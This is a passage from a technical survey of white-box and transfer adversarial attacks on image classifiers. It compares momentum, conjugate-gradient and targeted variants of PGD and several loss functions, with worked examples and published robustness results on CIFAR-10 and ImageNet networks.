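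BIM would have reversed the second pixel immediately and moved to (0.06, 0). The reversal is correct here and momentum delays it, so BIM fools the classifier at step 3 and MI-FGSM at step 5.

Momentum does better than plain PGD on the earlier model, m = δ₁ − 1000(δ₂ − 0.053)². With α = 0.04, PGD moves δ₂ back and forth between 0.04 and 0.08 forever. MI-FGSM moves it to the edge of the box at 0.10 and then back to 0.06, where the classifier errs. This is partly luck, because clipping at the edge happens to shift the values that later steps can reach. The next step moves δ₂ to 0.02, where the classifier is correct again, so the attack must keep the best point it has found.

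### Looking ahead

Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, adapted a 1983 optimization method by Yurii Nesterov. Their attack, NI-FGSM, computes the gradient at the point to which the accumulated momentum is about to carry the image:

x̃ᵗ = xᵗ + α · μ · gᵗ

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ∇ₓL(θ, x̃ᵗ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(θ, x̃ᵗ, y)‖₁

The update still adds α · sign(gᵗ⁺¹) to xᵗ and then clips the result. If the momentum is about to carry the image too far, the gradient at x̃ᵗ can correct it one step earlier.

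On the curved model, the first step is the same as before. At the second step, the attack looks ahead from (0.03, −0.03) to (0.0525, −0.0375), where the gradient is (1.5, 1.1).

| Second step | Gradient used | Vector whose signs set the step | New point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | (1.8, 0.2) | (1.8, 0.2) | (0.06, 0) |
| MI-FGSM | (1.8, 0.2) | (1.65, −0.15) | (0.06, −0.06) |
| NI-FGSM | (1.5, 1.1) | (1.33, 0.17) | (0.06, 0) |

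The second gradient entry is larger farther along the path, so it overcomes the old momentum, and NI-FGSM succeeds at step 3, like BIM. On the cycling model, though, looking ahead prevents the overshoot that let MI-FGSM escape, and NI-FGSM alternates between 0.04 and 0.08 for at least ten steps.

On real images, the look-ahead in the printed formula is too small to matter. After ten steps, the L1 norm of g is at most 10, spread over about 268,000 pixel values in a 299 × 299 colour image, so the look-ahead moves the average pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of one step. Dividing each gradient by its mean absolute entry instead of its L1 norm fixes this. This change does not affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of g.

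### Success on the attacked network and transfer

Both papers attacked the undefended Inception v3 with ε = 16/255 and tested the resulting images on other networks. The last column shows results for a network defended by ensemble adversarial training, which trains on adversarial images made with several other networks.

| Attack | Source | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
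|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Dong and colleagues | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 4.8% |
| BIM | Dong and colleagues | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | Dong and colleagues | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| BIM | Lin and colleagues | 99.9% | 20.7% | 18.5% | 2.9% |
| PGD | Lin and colleagues | 99.5% | 17.3% | 15.1% | 3.1% |
| NI-FGSM | Lin and colleagues | 100.0% | 52.6% | 51.4% | 6.4% |

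Momentum more than doubles the rate of transfer to the undefended networks, but the rates in the first column are already too high to improve. Dong and colleagues also attacked three other networks, where adding momentum to BIM never raised white-box success and lowered it by at most 0.1 points. Their experiments therefore can't show whether momentum helps to break a network that resists BIM.

NI-FGSM has a smaller advantage over MI-FGSM, but Lin and colleagues found that it transferred better at every iteration count they tried from 4 to 16. The gap of three or four points in the table is only a rough estimate, because the two papers used different image samples and possibly different numbers of steps.

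Dong and colleagues attribute BIM's poor transfer to overfitting, as Kurakin and colleagues had. BIM's transfer rate falls as the number of iterations rises, while MI-FGSM's stays high. Successive MI-FGSM updates also point in more similar directions, which may carry the image past small regions of error that other networks don't share. Dong and colleagues also mention a simpler possible explanation, that MI-FGSM's perturbations transfer better because they are larger. With steps of ε/T, a pixel whose updates reverse direction ends up closer to its original value, so steadier directions produce perturbations with a larger L2 norm. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

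Attacking several networks at once helped more against defended targets. When both attacks used the averaged logits of six networks, MI-FGSM fooled a seventh, defended network on 40.3% of images, compared with 18.7% for BIM. Both fooled the six attacked networks more than 99% of the time.

Most later work on momentum has also focused on transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) also accumulates gradients from points sampled along the previous gradient's direction. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds adaptive scaling to MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and six related attacks, and reports consistently higher success rates.

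### Transfer to robust networks

These gains nearly disappear against modern robust networks. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) made adversarial images with an undefended WideResNet-50-2 and tested them on robust ImageNet networks at ε = 4/255. For comparison, they also report the success rate of AutoAttack with full access to each target.

| Robust target | MI-FGSM, by transfer | AutoAttack |
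|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.28% | 50.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.68% | 43.84% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 1.34% | 42.87% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.49% | 25.95% |
| Swin-L | 0.56% | 25.98% |

On the ResNet-50, AutoAttack succeeds 26 times as often as the transfer attack. Testing this network only with transferred images would greatly overestimate its robustness. The same transfer attack succeeded on more than 40% of images against an undefended ResNet-50.

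Better optimization did little to close the gap. Variance tuning, which also uses gradients from nearby points, raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the robust ResNet-50 from 1.68% to 1.89%. In another test, apparently at ε = 16/255, running five times as many iterations raised the success rate from 10.52% to 12.67%.

Changing the source network, which is used to make the adversarial images, mattered more. When Djilani and colleagues replaced an undefended source network with a robust one, success against robust targets rose by about 6.4 points on average across the attacks they tested. The gradients of robust networks resemble each other more than they resemble those of undefended networks, even when the architectures differ. Against an undefended target, however, robust source networks made the attacks much weaker.

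### Adam

Adam is a standard optimizer for training neural networks. As well as an average of past gradients, u, it keeps an average of their squares, v. For each pixel value, with Adam's default constants, the update is

u ← 0.9u + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

x ← P( x + α · û / √v̂ )

Here g is the current gradient entry and P is projection. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so û and v̂ are u and v divided by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and 1 − 0.999ᵗ at step t. (A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.)

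Adam's first step equals a signed step, because û/√v̂ is then g/|g|. After that, a pixel value whose gradient stays the same keeps moving by α, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less. If Adam climbs m on the curved model with α = 0.03, its second step moves the first pixel by 0.029 and the second by −0.015. The second pixel still moves in the wrong direction, but half as far as under MI-FGSM.

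Gowal and colleagues found that Adam gave the most consistent results of the optimizers they tried in PGD. They were concerned with white-box success rather than transfer. Signed steps were sometimes more efficient, for example on networks with sigmoid activations, which flatten for large inputs. Their published accuracies don't isolate Adam's contribution.

### Auto Conjugate Gradient

Steepest ascent tends to zigzag when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. The conjugate gradient method was designed for such problems. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura and colleagues used it to build Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), a white-box attack. Write gᵏ for the gradient at the current image xᵏ, and sᵏ for the search direction. Each iteration computes

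yᵏ⁻¹ = gᵏ⁻¹ − gᵏ

βᵏ = −⟨gᵏ, yᵏ⁻¹⟩ / ⟨sᵏ⁻¹, yᵏ⁻¹⟩

sᵏ = gᵏ + βᵏ · sᵏ⁻¹

xᵏ⁺¹ = P( xᵏ + η · sign(sᵏ) )

The angle brackets denote an inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The first direction is the gradient, and β is set to zero if its denominator is zero. ACG keeps APGD's step-size rule but drops its momentum term.

This value of β makes sᵏ perpendicular to yᵏ⁻¹, the change in the gradient over the last step. On a quadratic function, moving in such a direction leaves the slope along the previous direction unchanged, so it doesn't undo earlier progress. With exact line searches, the method then finds the optimum of a strictly convex quadratic in at most as many steps as there are variables. ACG uses signed steps, projection and a non-quadratic loss, each of which breaks this guarantee, so the evidence for it is experimental.

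On the curved model, ACG differs from ordinary momentum because β is negative. After the first step, s⁰ = (3, −1), g¹ = (1.8, 0.2) and y⁰ = (1.2, −1.2), which gives β = −0.4 and s¹ = (0.6, 0.6). ACG therefore subtracts part of the old direction and turns more sharply than MI-FGSM, which added the old gradient and kept moving the second pixel the wrong way.

Many conjugate gradient methods replace negative values of β with zero. When Yamamura and colleagues tried this with ACG on three networks, it changed β in 30–41% of iterations and removed most or all of ACG's advantage over APGD.

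They compared ACG and APGD on 64 robust networks, using the margin loss and 100 iterations per run. With five runs of each attack, ACG was stronger on 63 networks. A single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three-quarters of the networks. The two attacks took about the same time per iteration. The accuracies below are for five of the networks and are converted from their success rates.

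| Network | Dataset | APGD, 1 run | ACG, 1 run | APGD, 5 runs | ACG, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4, margin-maximizing training | CIFAR-10 | 51.27% | 46.60% | 50.33% | 44.23% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | CIFAR-10 | 60.62% | 60.32% | 60.41% | 59.97% |
| WideResNet-70-16, generated images | CIFAR-10 | 67.75% | 67.29% | 67.43% | 66.96% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 37.28% | 36.94% | 37.14% | 36.30% |
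| WideResNet-34-10, the exception | CIFAR-100 | 31.47% | 31.88% | 31.26% | 31.48% |

The first row is unusual. On most networks, ACG's advantage was between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

ACG's advantage over APGD seems to come from searching more widely. The margin loss pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. On the CIFAR-10 networks, that class changed at least once during the attack for 42.47% of images under ACG, but for only 1.36% under APGD. Among images that only ACG broke, the two attacks ended up targeting different classes 96% of the time. APGD often stays near one edge of the box, where its steps point outwards and projection cancels much of the movement. ACG's consecutive points are farther apart than APGD's, and its last ten points are less tightly clustered.

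The wider search matters most early in the attack. On the network in the first row, Yamamura and colleagues used conjugate directions only while the step size was 2ε, then switched to ordinary gradients. Accuracy fell to 44.23%, the same as with ACG throughout. The reverse order left accuracy at 49.15%, close to APGD's 50.33%. ACG had by far its largest CIFAR-10 advantage on this network, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

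β can also become too large. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* found that its absolute value was below 10 in some iterations but reached about 500 in others. The old direction then swamps the new gradient, and the attack takes nearly the same step again. A revised attack, ReACG, recomputes β from gradients scaled to unit length when it is too large, and checks the step size at different points in the run.

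On ten robust ImageNet networks, with the margin loss, ACG lowered accuracy by 0.36 to 0.70 percentage points more than APGD did, and ReACG lowered it by a further 0.10 to 0.34 points. In the same study, APGD was the strongest of the three attacks on 3 of the 20 CIFAR networks, all 3 of which combine a ResNet-152 with a WideResNet-70-16. On one of them, accuracy was 40.70% under APGD and 41.60% under ReACG.

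## Cross-entropy, margin and scale-invariant losses

Momentum and step-size rules determine how an attack uses its gradients, but the gradients depend on the loss. A poor choice of loss can make an otherwise well-tuned attack fail, as cross-entropy did on the CIFAR-10 network where most gradient entries rounded to zero.

### Three losses and their gradients

Let y be the true class and w the wrong class with the highest logit. Let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The three usual surrogate losses are

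cross-entropy = −z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

margin = z_w − z_y

DLR = (z_w − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The pixels affect each loss only through the logits, so the chain rule gives the input gradient as a weighted sum:

∇ₓL = Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢ) ∇ₓzᵢ

The losses differ only in the weights ∂L/∂zᵢ.

For cross-entropy, differentiating the logarithm gives each wrong class the weight pᵢ, its softmax probability, and the true class the weight p_y − 1. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the gradient can also be written as

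∇ₓCE = Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ(zᵢ − z_y), summed over the wrong classes

Cross-entropy therefore pushes the image towards every wrong class, and hardest towards the most probable ones. The margin loss pushes only towards w, with weight 1 for w, −1 for y and 0 for the other classes. With two classes, the two losses give identical signed steps in exact arithmetic.

DLR needs at least three classes. While the prediction is correct, z₍₁₎ is z_y and z_w is the second-largest logit. Writing D for z_y − z₍₃₎, the quotient rule gives these weights:

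- true class: −(z_w − z₍₃₎)/D²
- highest wrong class: 1/D
- third class: −(z_y − z_w)/D²

For the logits (5, 4, 1), with the true class first, the three losses give the following.

| Loss | Value | Weight, true class | Weight, second class | Weight, third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.327 | −0.279 | 0.265 | 0.013 |
| Margin | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.25 | −0.1875 | 0.25 | −0.0625 |

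All three lower the true logit and raise its nearest rival. Cross-entropy also raises the third logit slightly, while DLR lowers it.

### Before and after the decision flips

The margin and DLR losses are negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold.

The absolute values of the cross-entropy weights sum to 2(1 − p_y), so the weights are smallest when the classifier is confidently correct. They grow as the attack lowers p_y and approach their maximum after the prediction flips, when an attack that needs only one misclassification could stop. The margin weights stay the same throughout.

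DLR lies between −1 and 0 until the classification changes. Croce and Hein chose its denominator to favour points where the second-largest logit is close to the largest and well above the third-largest. As a side effect, lowering the third logit from 1 to −5 in the example raises DLR from −0.25 to −0.1, although the margin is still −1 and the decision is no closer to changing.

After the flip, DLR keeps rising until the true class drops to third place. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so the loss is 1 and its gradient is zero. This would matter only in adversarial training, where the attack continues after it succeeds.

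An attack on a randomized classifier benefits from lowering the true class's probability even after the prediction flips, because an image that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next run. Croce and Hein attacked three such classifiers on CIFAR-10, averaging 20 gradients at each step. APGD with cross-entropy was stronger than APGD with DLR on all three, by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points.

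### Logits a hundred times larger

Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant never changes the predicted class, but it can change the loss.

| Quantity | Logits (5, 4, 1) | Logits (500, 400, 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | first | first |
| Margin | −1 | −100 |
| DLR | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.327 | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

DLR is scale-invariant: its numerator and denominator grow by the same factor, which cancels. Its input gradient is also unchanged.

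The cross-entropy gradient becomes too small for single precision, the usual number format for neural networks. The second class now has probability e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the smallest positive number in single precision is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The true class's probability rounds to exactly 1, so its weight, p_y − 1, is exactly zero. The second class's weight is still above zero at first, but backpropagation multiplies it by other small numbers and the product rounds to zero. A gradient entry of zero has no sign, so PGD doesn't move that pixel.

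*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) reports that, in single precision, e^(−Δ) becomes zero at Δ = 103.28, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. Part of the gradient disappears at a much smaller gap. Once Δ passes about 17, 1 + e^(−Δ) rounds to 1, and the true class's weight in the gradient becomes zero while the other classes' weights remain. The attack then follows a gradient that has terms for raising the wrong logits but none for lowering the true one.

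Croce and Hein showed the effect on Atzmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the network from the start of this section. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 images at ε = 0.031, first with the original logits and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Rescaling restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness, even though it doesn't change the network's predictions.

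Yu and Xu measured Δ for the same network and found gaps in the thousands, with some near 25,000. Dividing a gap of 5,000 by 10 still leaves it large enough to cause underflow, but dividing it by 1,000 reduces it to 5.

The margin loss is not scale-invariant either, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle disable it too. In practice it is much less sensitive to rescaling than cross-entropy. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the margin loss's input gradient by 100, which leaves the sign of every entry unchanged. APGD's rule for shrinking its steps is also unaffected, because it depends only on whether the loss increased.

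### Comparing the losses on 43 networks

In the comparison of 43 networks described earlier, average accuracy under APGD was about 4.5 points lower with the margin loss than with cross-entropy, and almost another point lower with DLR. A few unusual networks account for most of these differences. The table gives accuracy under APGD for seven of the 43, rounded to whole percentages.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
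|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| ResNet-110 without adversarial training | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79% | 40% | 45% |
| Feature scattering | 62% | 52% | 49% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, second network | 68% | 64% | 37% |

Cross-entropy fails completely on the ResNet-110, where attacks with the other two losses show that the network has no robustness. The ResNet-110, Atzmon and colleagues' network, and one MNIST network together account for about three-quarters of the average gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss. The choice of loss makes little difference on the first two networks in the table, and cross-entropy is the strongest of the three losses on Mądry and colleagues' network.

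DLR's advantage over the margin loss is even more concentrated, coming from five networks: the last three in the table, another trained with the bilateral method and one trained with sensible adversarial learning. On the other 38, average accuracy is about 0.6 points lower with the margin loss than with DLR. PGD with these two losses also works best with very large steps on the five networks, which suggests that their loss surfaces are badly distorted.

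Croce and Hein prefer DLR because its failures are less severe. They compared the best result for each loss across APGD and six versions of PGD, and found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. This is a good reason to use DLR when testing unfamiliar defences. But its advantage doesn't seem to come from scale invariance, since the margin loss shows one of its clearest improvements over DLR on the network by Atzmon and colleagues, which has the enormous logits that DLR was designed to handle.

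For L2 attacks, Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses. Because no single loss is best under L∞, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* proposes switching between losses during a run.

### Where the margin loss came from

The margin loss is also called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner (2016), who compared seven objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Their attack was not PGD. It looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a network choose a particular target class t, by minimizing

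‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

Here f is meant to be zero or negative exactly when the network predicts t, and the constant c balances keeping the perturbation small against making the attack succeed. For each objective, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c and ran 10,000 steps of Adam with each. The table gives results for four of the objectives, with an average target class and with clipping to keep the pixels valid. The mean L2 perturbation size includes only successful attacks.

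| Objective based on | Success rate | Mean L2 size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Margin between logits | 100% | 3.41 |
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.11 |
| Margin between probabilities | 74% | 15.06 |
| Target class's probability | 71% | 7.60 |

Attacks using the logit margin needed perturbations about 17% smaller than those using cross-entropy. Two other objectives came within 2% of the logit margin, so the exact formula mattered less than avoiding raw probabilities.

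Raw probabilities probably did badly because softmax is nearly flat when a network is confident. If the true class has a probability close to 1 and the target close to 0, small changes to the logits barely affect either probability. Targeted cross-entropy avoids this because its gradient with respect to the target's logit has size 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start. The gradient of untargeted cross-entropy can still vanish, because it scales with 1 − p_y, which is close to 0 when the network is confident in the true class.

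Carlini and Wagner set negative values of their margin objective to zero, so it stopped driving the attack further once the input was classified as the target. PGD uses the margin without this cut-off, so the loss keeps rising after the predicted class changes.

### Rescaling the logits at every step

Dividing the logits by a constant makes cross-entropy usable on networks with huge logits, but the right constant depends on the network and the image. Yu and Xu choose it automatically at every step. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

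MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ, y), with T = 1

The attack treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The rescaled logits always have a gap of 1 between the top two classes, so (5, 4, 1) stays the same and (500, 400, 100) becomes (5, 4, 1).

Yu and Xu tested the loss in 100-step PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The last column gives the lowest accuracy listed on RobustBench at the time, which came from ensembles of attacks that use at least 4,900 iterations.

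| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10, extra unlabelled data | 61.60% | 60.47% | 60.67% | 59.72% | 59.53% |
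| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 29.60% | 29.22% |

MIFPE was the strongest of the four losses on every network tested, and it usually came within half a point of the ensembles, which need much more computation.

Floating-point underflow could explain the first row but not the others. Δ never exceeds 10 on the TRADES network and is mostly below 1 on the hypersphere network, so nothing underflows. Yu and Xu attribute these gains to smaller rounding errors, which they found to be lowest near T = 1.

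Their own test of numerical precision is evidence against rounding errors as the cause. They attacked the TRADES network in half, single and double precision, and ordinary PGD gave almost the same robust accuracy in all three. Changing T also had a similar effect on accuracy at each precision, except that underflow set in at different points. If rounding errors were weakening the attack, double precision should have removed most of the problem.

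A more likely explanation is that rescaling changes how cross-entropy distributes weight among the wrong classes. With logits (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), ordinary cross-entropy gives the second class 57% of this weight and the third class 43%, although the third is four times as far behind the true class. MIFPE rescales the logits to (5, 4, 1), which changes the split to 95% and 5%. As the image approaches the decision boundary, Δ shrinks and MIFPE puts almost all the weight on the nearest wrong class, like the margin loss. Farther from the boundary, it can still give weight to several classes. This would explain why the hypersphere network, which has very small gaps, has the largest gain of any network except the one with underflow.

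Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced T = 1 with a value recalculated at every step to minimize a bound on the relative rounding error. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than T = 1 did, and the attack was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks. So either T = 1 was already close to the best choice, or the exact value matters little.

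### The probability-margin loss

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, returned to an idea that had done badly in 2016, the margin between probabilities:

PM = p_w − p_y

Its weights are

- true class: −p_y(1 − p_y + p_w)
- highest wrong class: p_w(1 − p_w + p_y)
- every other class i: pᵢ(p_y − p_w)

For the logits (5, 4, 1), the loss is −0.456 and the weights are −0.392, 0.386 and 0.006. Before the prediction flips, the loss slightly raises the logits of the other wrong classes, as cross-entropy does. At the boundary, p_y equals p_w, so the other classes have zero weight and the direction is the same as for the logit margin. After the flip, the loss lowers the other classes' logits.

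Xie and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a mixture of two cross-entropy losses:

∇ₓPM = p_y ∇ₓ(−log p_y) + p_w ∇ₓ(log p_w)

The first term moves the image away from the true class, and the second moves it towards w. Adding the two with equal weights gives the logit margin, because log p_w − log p_y = z_w − z_y.

They tested the loss on 29 of the highest-ranked RobustBench networks, using 100 steps. These are four of the results with ordinary PGD.

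| Network | Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.60% | 71.61% | 71.56% | 71.34% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19% | 43.93% | 43.90% | 43.66% |
| Swin-L | ImageNet | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 58.42% | 59.17% | 58.63% | 57.24% |

The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy of the four losses on all 29 networks. Its advantage was largest on ImageNet, where accuracy averaged 1.2 points lower than with the best of the other three. With 1,000 classes, an image is more likely to have several plausible wrong classes, so a loss computed from only one of them may fix the attack on that class too early.

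This comparison leaves out MIFPE, which Xie and colleagues report separately. With ordinary PGD, MIFPE lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points more than the probability margin did on 28 of the 29 networks. The exception was an ImageNet defence that mixes classifiers, where accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin.

The probability margin is also not scale-invariant. At logits (500, 400, 100), p_y rounds to 1 and p_w is almost zero, so the margin's gradient vanishes like the cross-entropy gradient. This probably explains why the same idea failed in 2016, when the targets were confident undefended networks. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, but networks with a new defence may not be.

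The strongest results in the study come from a two-stage attack that uses the probability margin. The first stage optimizes only one of the margin's two terms. An earlier attack has the same two stages but uses the logit margin. The probability-margin version was stronger on all 29 networks, by up to 0.55 points.

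## Targeting each class in turn and combining losses

An attack that uses the margin loss can fail because no allowed perturbation reaches the wrong class with the highest logit, even though another wrong class is within reach in a different direction.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a single input value and three classes. The following numbers fit their example. Let class 0 be the true class, let δ lie between −1 and 1, and let

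z₁ − z₀ = −0.5 + 0.4δ

z₂ − z₀ = −0.5 − 0.8δ

The classifier errs when either difference is positive. The first never exceeds −0.1, so the attack cannot produce class 1. The second rises to 0.3 at δ = −1. The margin loss is the larger of the two differences, and it increases on both sides of its minimum at δ = 0. A run that starts to the right of 0 moves towards class 1 and stops at δ = 1, where the classifier is still correct, while a run that starts to the left reaches class 2 and succeeds. Half of all random starts fail, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

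Cross-entropy also has a valley, but at δ = 0.58, because its gradient includes both wrong classes and class 2's difference is steeper. About 79% of random starts then succeed. The example becomes harder if the valley lies close to the left edge, because most starts then lead to class 1. Gowal and colleagues illustrate a case where two runs with the margin loss succeed only 25% of the time.

### One run for each wrong class

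Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class t, with the loss z_t − z_y. As with random restarts, one successful run is enough. In the example, the run for class 1 fails, but the run for class 2 succeeds from any starting point.

Gowal and colleagues proved that targeting each class in turn finds the allowed perturbation with the highest margin if the logits are linear functions of the input throughout the allowed set and the set is convex. With C classes, this takes C − 1 runs, which find an adversarial example if there is one. Each difference z_t − z_y is linear, and a linear function on a convex set has no local maximum that isn't also global, so each run reaches the highest value for its class. The highest possible margin is the largest of these C − 1 values. The untargeted margin loss has no such guarantee, because the maximum of several linear functions is convex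 and can have separate local maxima at different edges of the set.

To see how often this matters, they randomly drew the weights and biases of a million three-class linear classifiers and attacked each one twice with ordinary PGD. When an adversarial example existed, PGD found one 96.16% of the time. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. A robust classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD is most likely to miss adversarial examples on the most robust classifiers.

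Real networks aren't linear, although adversarially trained ones are often nearly linear around the data. Gowal and colleagues therefore compared the two attacks on public networks, using the same number of gradient computations for each. They searched for the best optimizer, loss and step size for ordinary PGD, but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted.

| Network | Runs of 1,000 steps | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
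|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

MultiTargeted does better than ordinary PGD on both CIFAR-10 networks and worse on MNIST. The differences are small, at most 63 images in 10,000, but ordinary PGD couldn't catch up on CIFAR-10 even with more restarts. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, one MultiTargeted run per class did better than hundreds of ordinary PGD runs.

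Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to a lack of linearity. They computed gradients at 100 random points around each of ten test images and measured how closely the gradients aligned, as they would in a linear model. The gradients aligned well on the CIFAR-10 networks but poorly on the MNIST network. A much smaller MNIST network was more linear, and on it MultiTargeted was 0.57 points stronger than ordinary PGD with the same amount of computation. On two larger MNIST networks, it was 0.40 and 0.98 points weaker. These results are consistent with the theorem, though they cover only three networks.

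The choice of attack can also change which network looks better. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with extra denoising layers looked more robust than the standard ResNet-152 trained by the same group, but the two did equally well under MultiTargeted.

### Targeted DLR

Croce and Hein made a targeted version of their scale-invariant DLR loss:

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

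With the original denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, the loss would be (z_t − z_y)/(z_y − z_t) = −1 whenever the true class ranks first and the target third, so its gradient would be zero. Replacing z₍₃₎ with the average of the third and fourth logits avoids this.

They ran APGD with this loss against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, and compared it with five runs of untargeted APGD on the ordinary DLR loss. The targeted attack gave lower accuracy on 35 of the 36 networks for datasets other than MNIST. The difference was typically two or three points, but it reached 11.7 points on the network trained with feature scattering and 12.5 on the one trained with sensible adversarial learning.

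The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attack had five, but the extra runs can't explain much of the gain. On the WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled data, going from one untargeted run to five lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 points, while targeting lowers it by another 1.1. The one exception among the 36 is the network that keeps only its strongest activations, whose output jumps as the input changes. On MNIST, the targeted attack was weaker on six of nine networks, as Gowal and colleagues also found.

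### Choosing the targets

Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet, so the attack may leave out the class that matters. The usual choice is the classes with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a high logit doesn't make a class easy to reach. For a linear classifier, the smallest L2 perturbation that takes the image to the boundary with class t has length

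(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇ₓz_t − ∇ₓz_y‖₂

The numerator is the gap to close, and the denominator is the rate at which it can close. A class with a gap of 1 and a rate of 1 is at distance 1, while a class with a gap of 2 and a rate of 4 is closer, at distance 0.5, even though its logit is lower.

Their attack, MALT, computes this distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits and runs targeted APGD with DLR against the nearest nine. For two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, the successful target classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Melamed and colleagues report that on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some that it didn't. MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack.

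The formula is for L2. Under L∞, the same argument would put the L1 norm of the gradient difference in the denominator, because L1 is the dual norm of L∞. This could change the order of the classes.

### When one logit drowns out the other

A run can go wrong even with the right target. The gradient of the margin loss is ∇ₓz_w − ∇ₓz_y, where y is the true class and w is the wrong class with the highest logit. Suppose that raising a pixel lowers the wrong logit at a rate of 1 and the true logit at a rate of 3. The margin then rises at a rate of 2, so the attack raises the pixel. But if the wrong logit would rise sharply once the pixel was lowered a little, the attack has moved the pixel the wrong way because the true logit's larger gradient outweighed the wrong logit's.

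Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Imbalanced Gradients* that this inflates the measured robustness of several defences. They ran 20-step PGD on four suspect networks, using only z_w as the loss. This partial loss gave a stronger attack than the full margin on all four, but a weaker one on a network with standard adversarial training, as one would expect.

Their margin decomposition attack (MD) splits a run into two stages:

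1. For the first 20 of 100 steps, it maximizes a single term, z_w in one run and −z_y in the next.
2. For the other 80 steps, it maximizes the full margin, starting from where the first stage ended.

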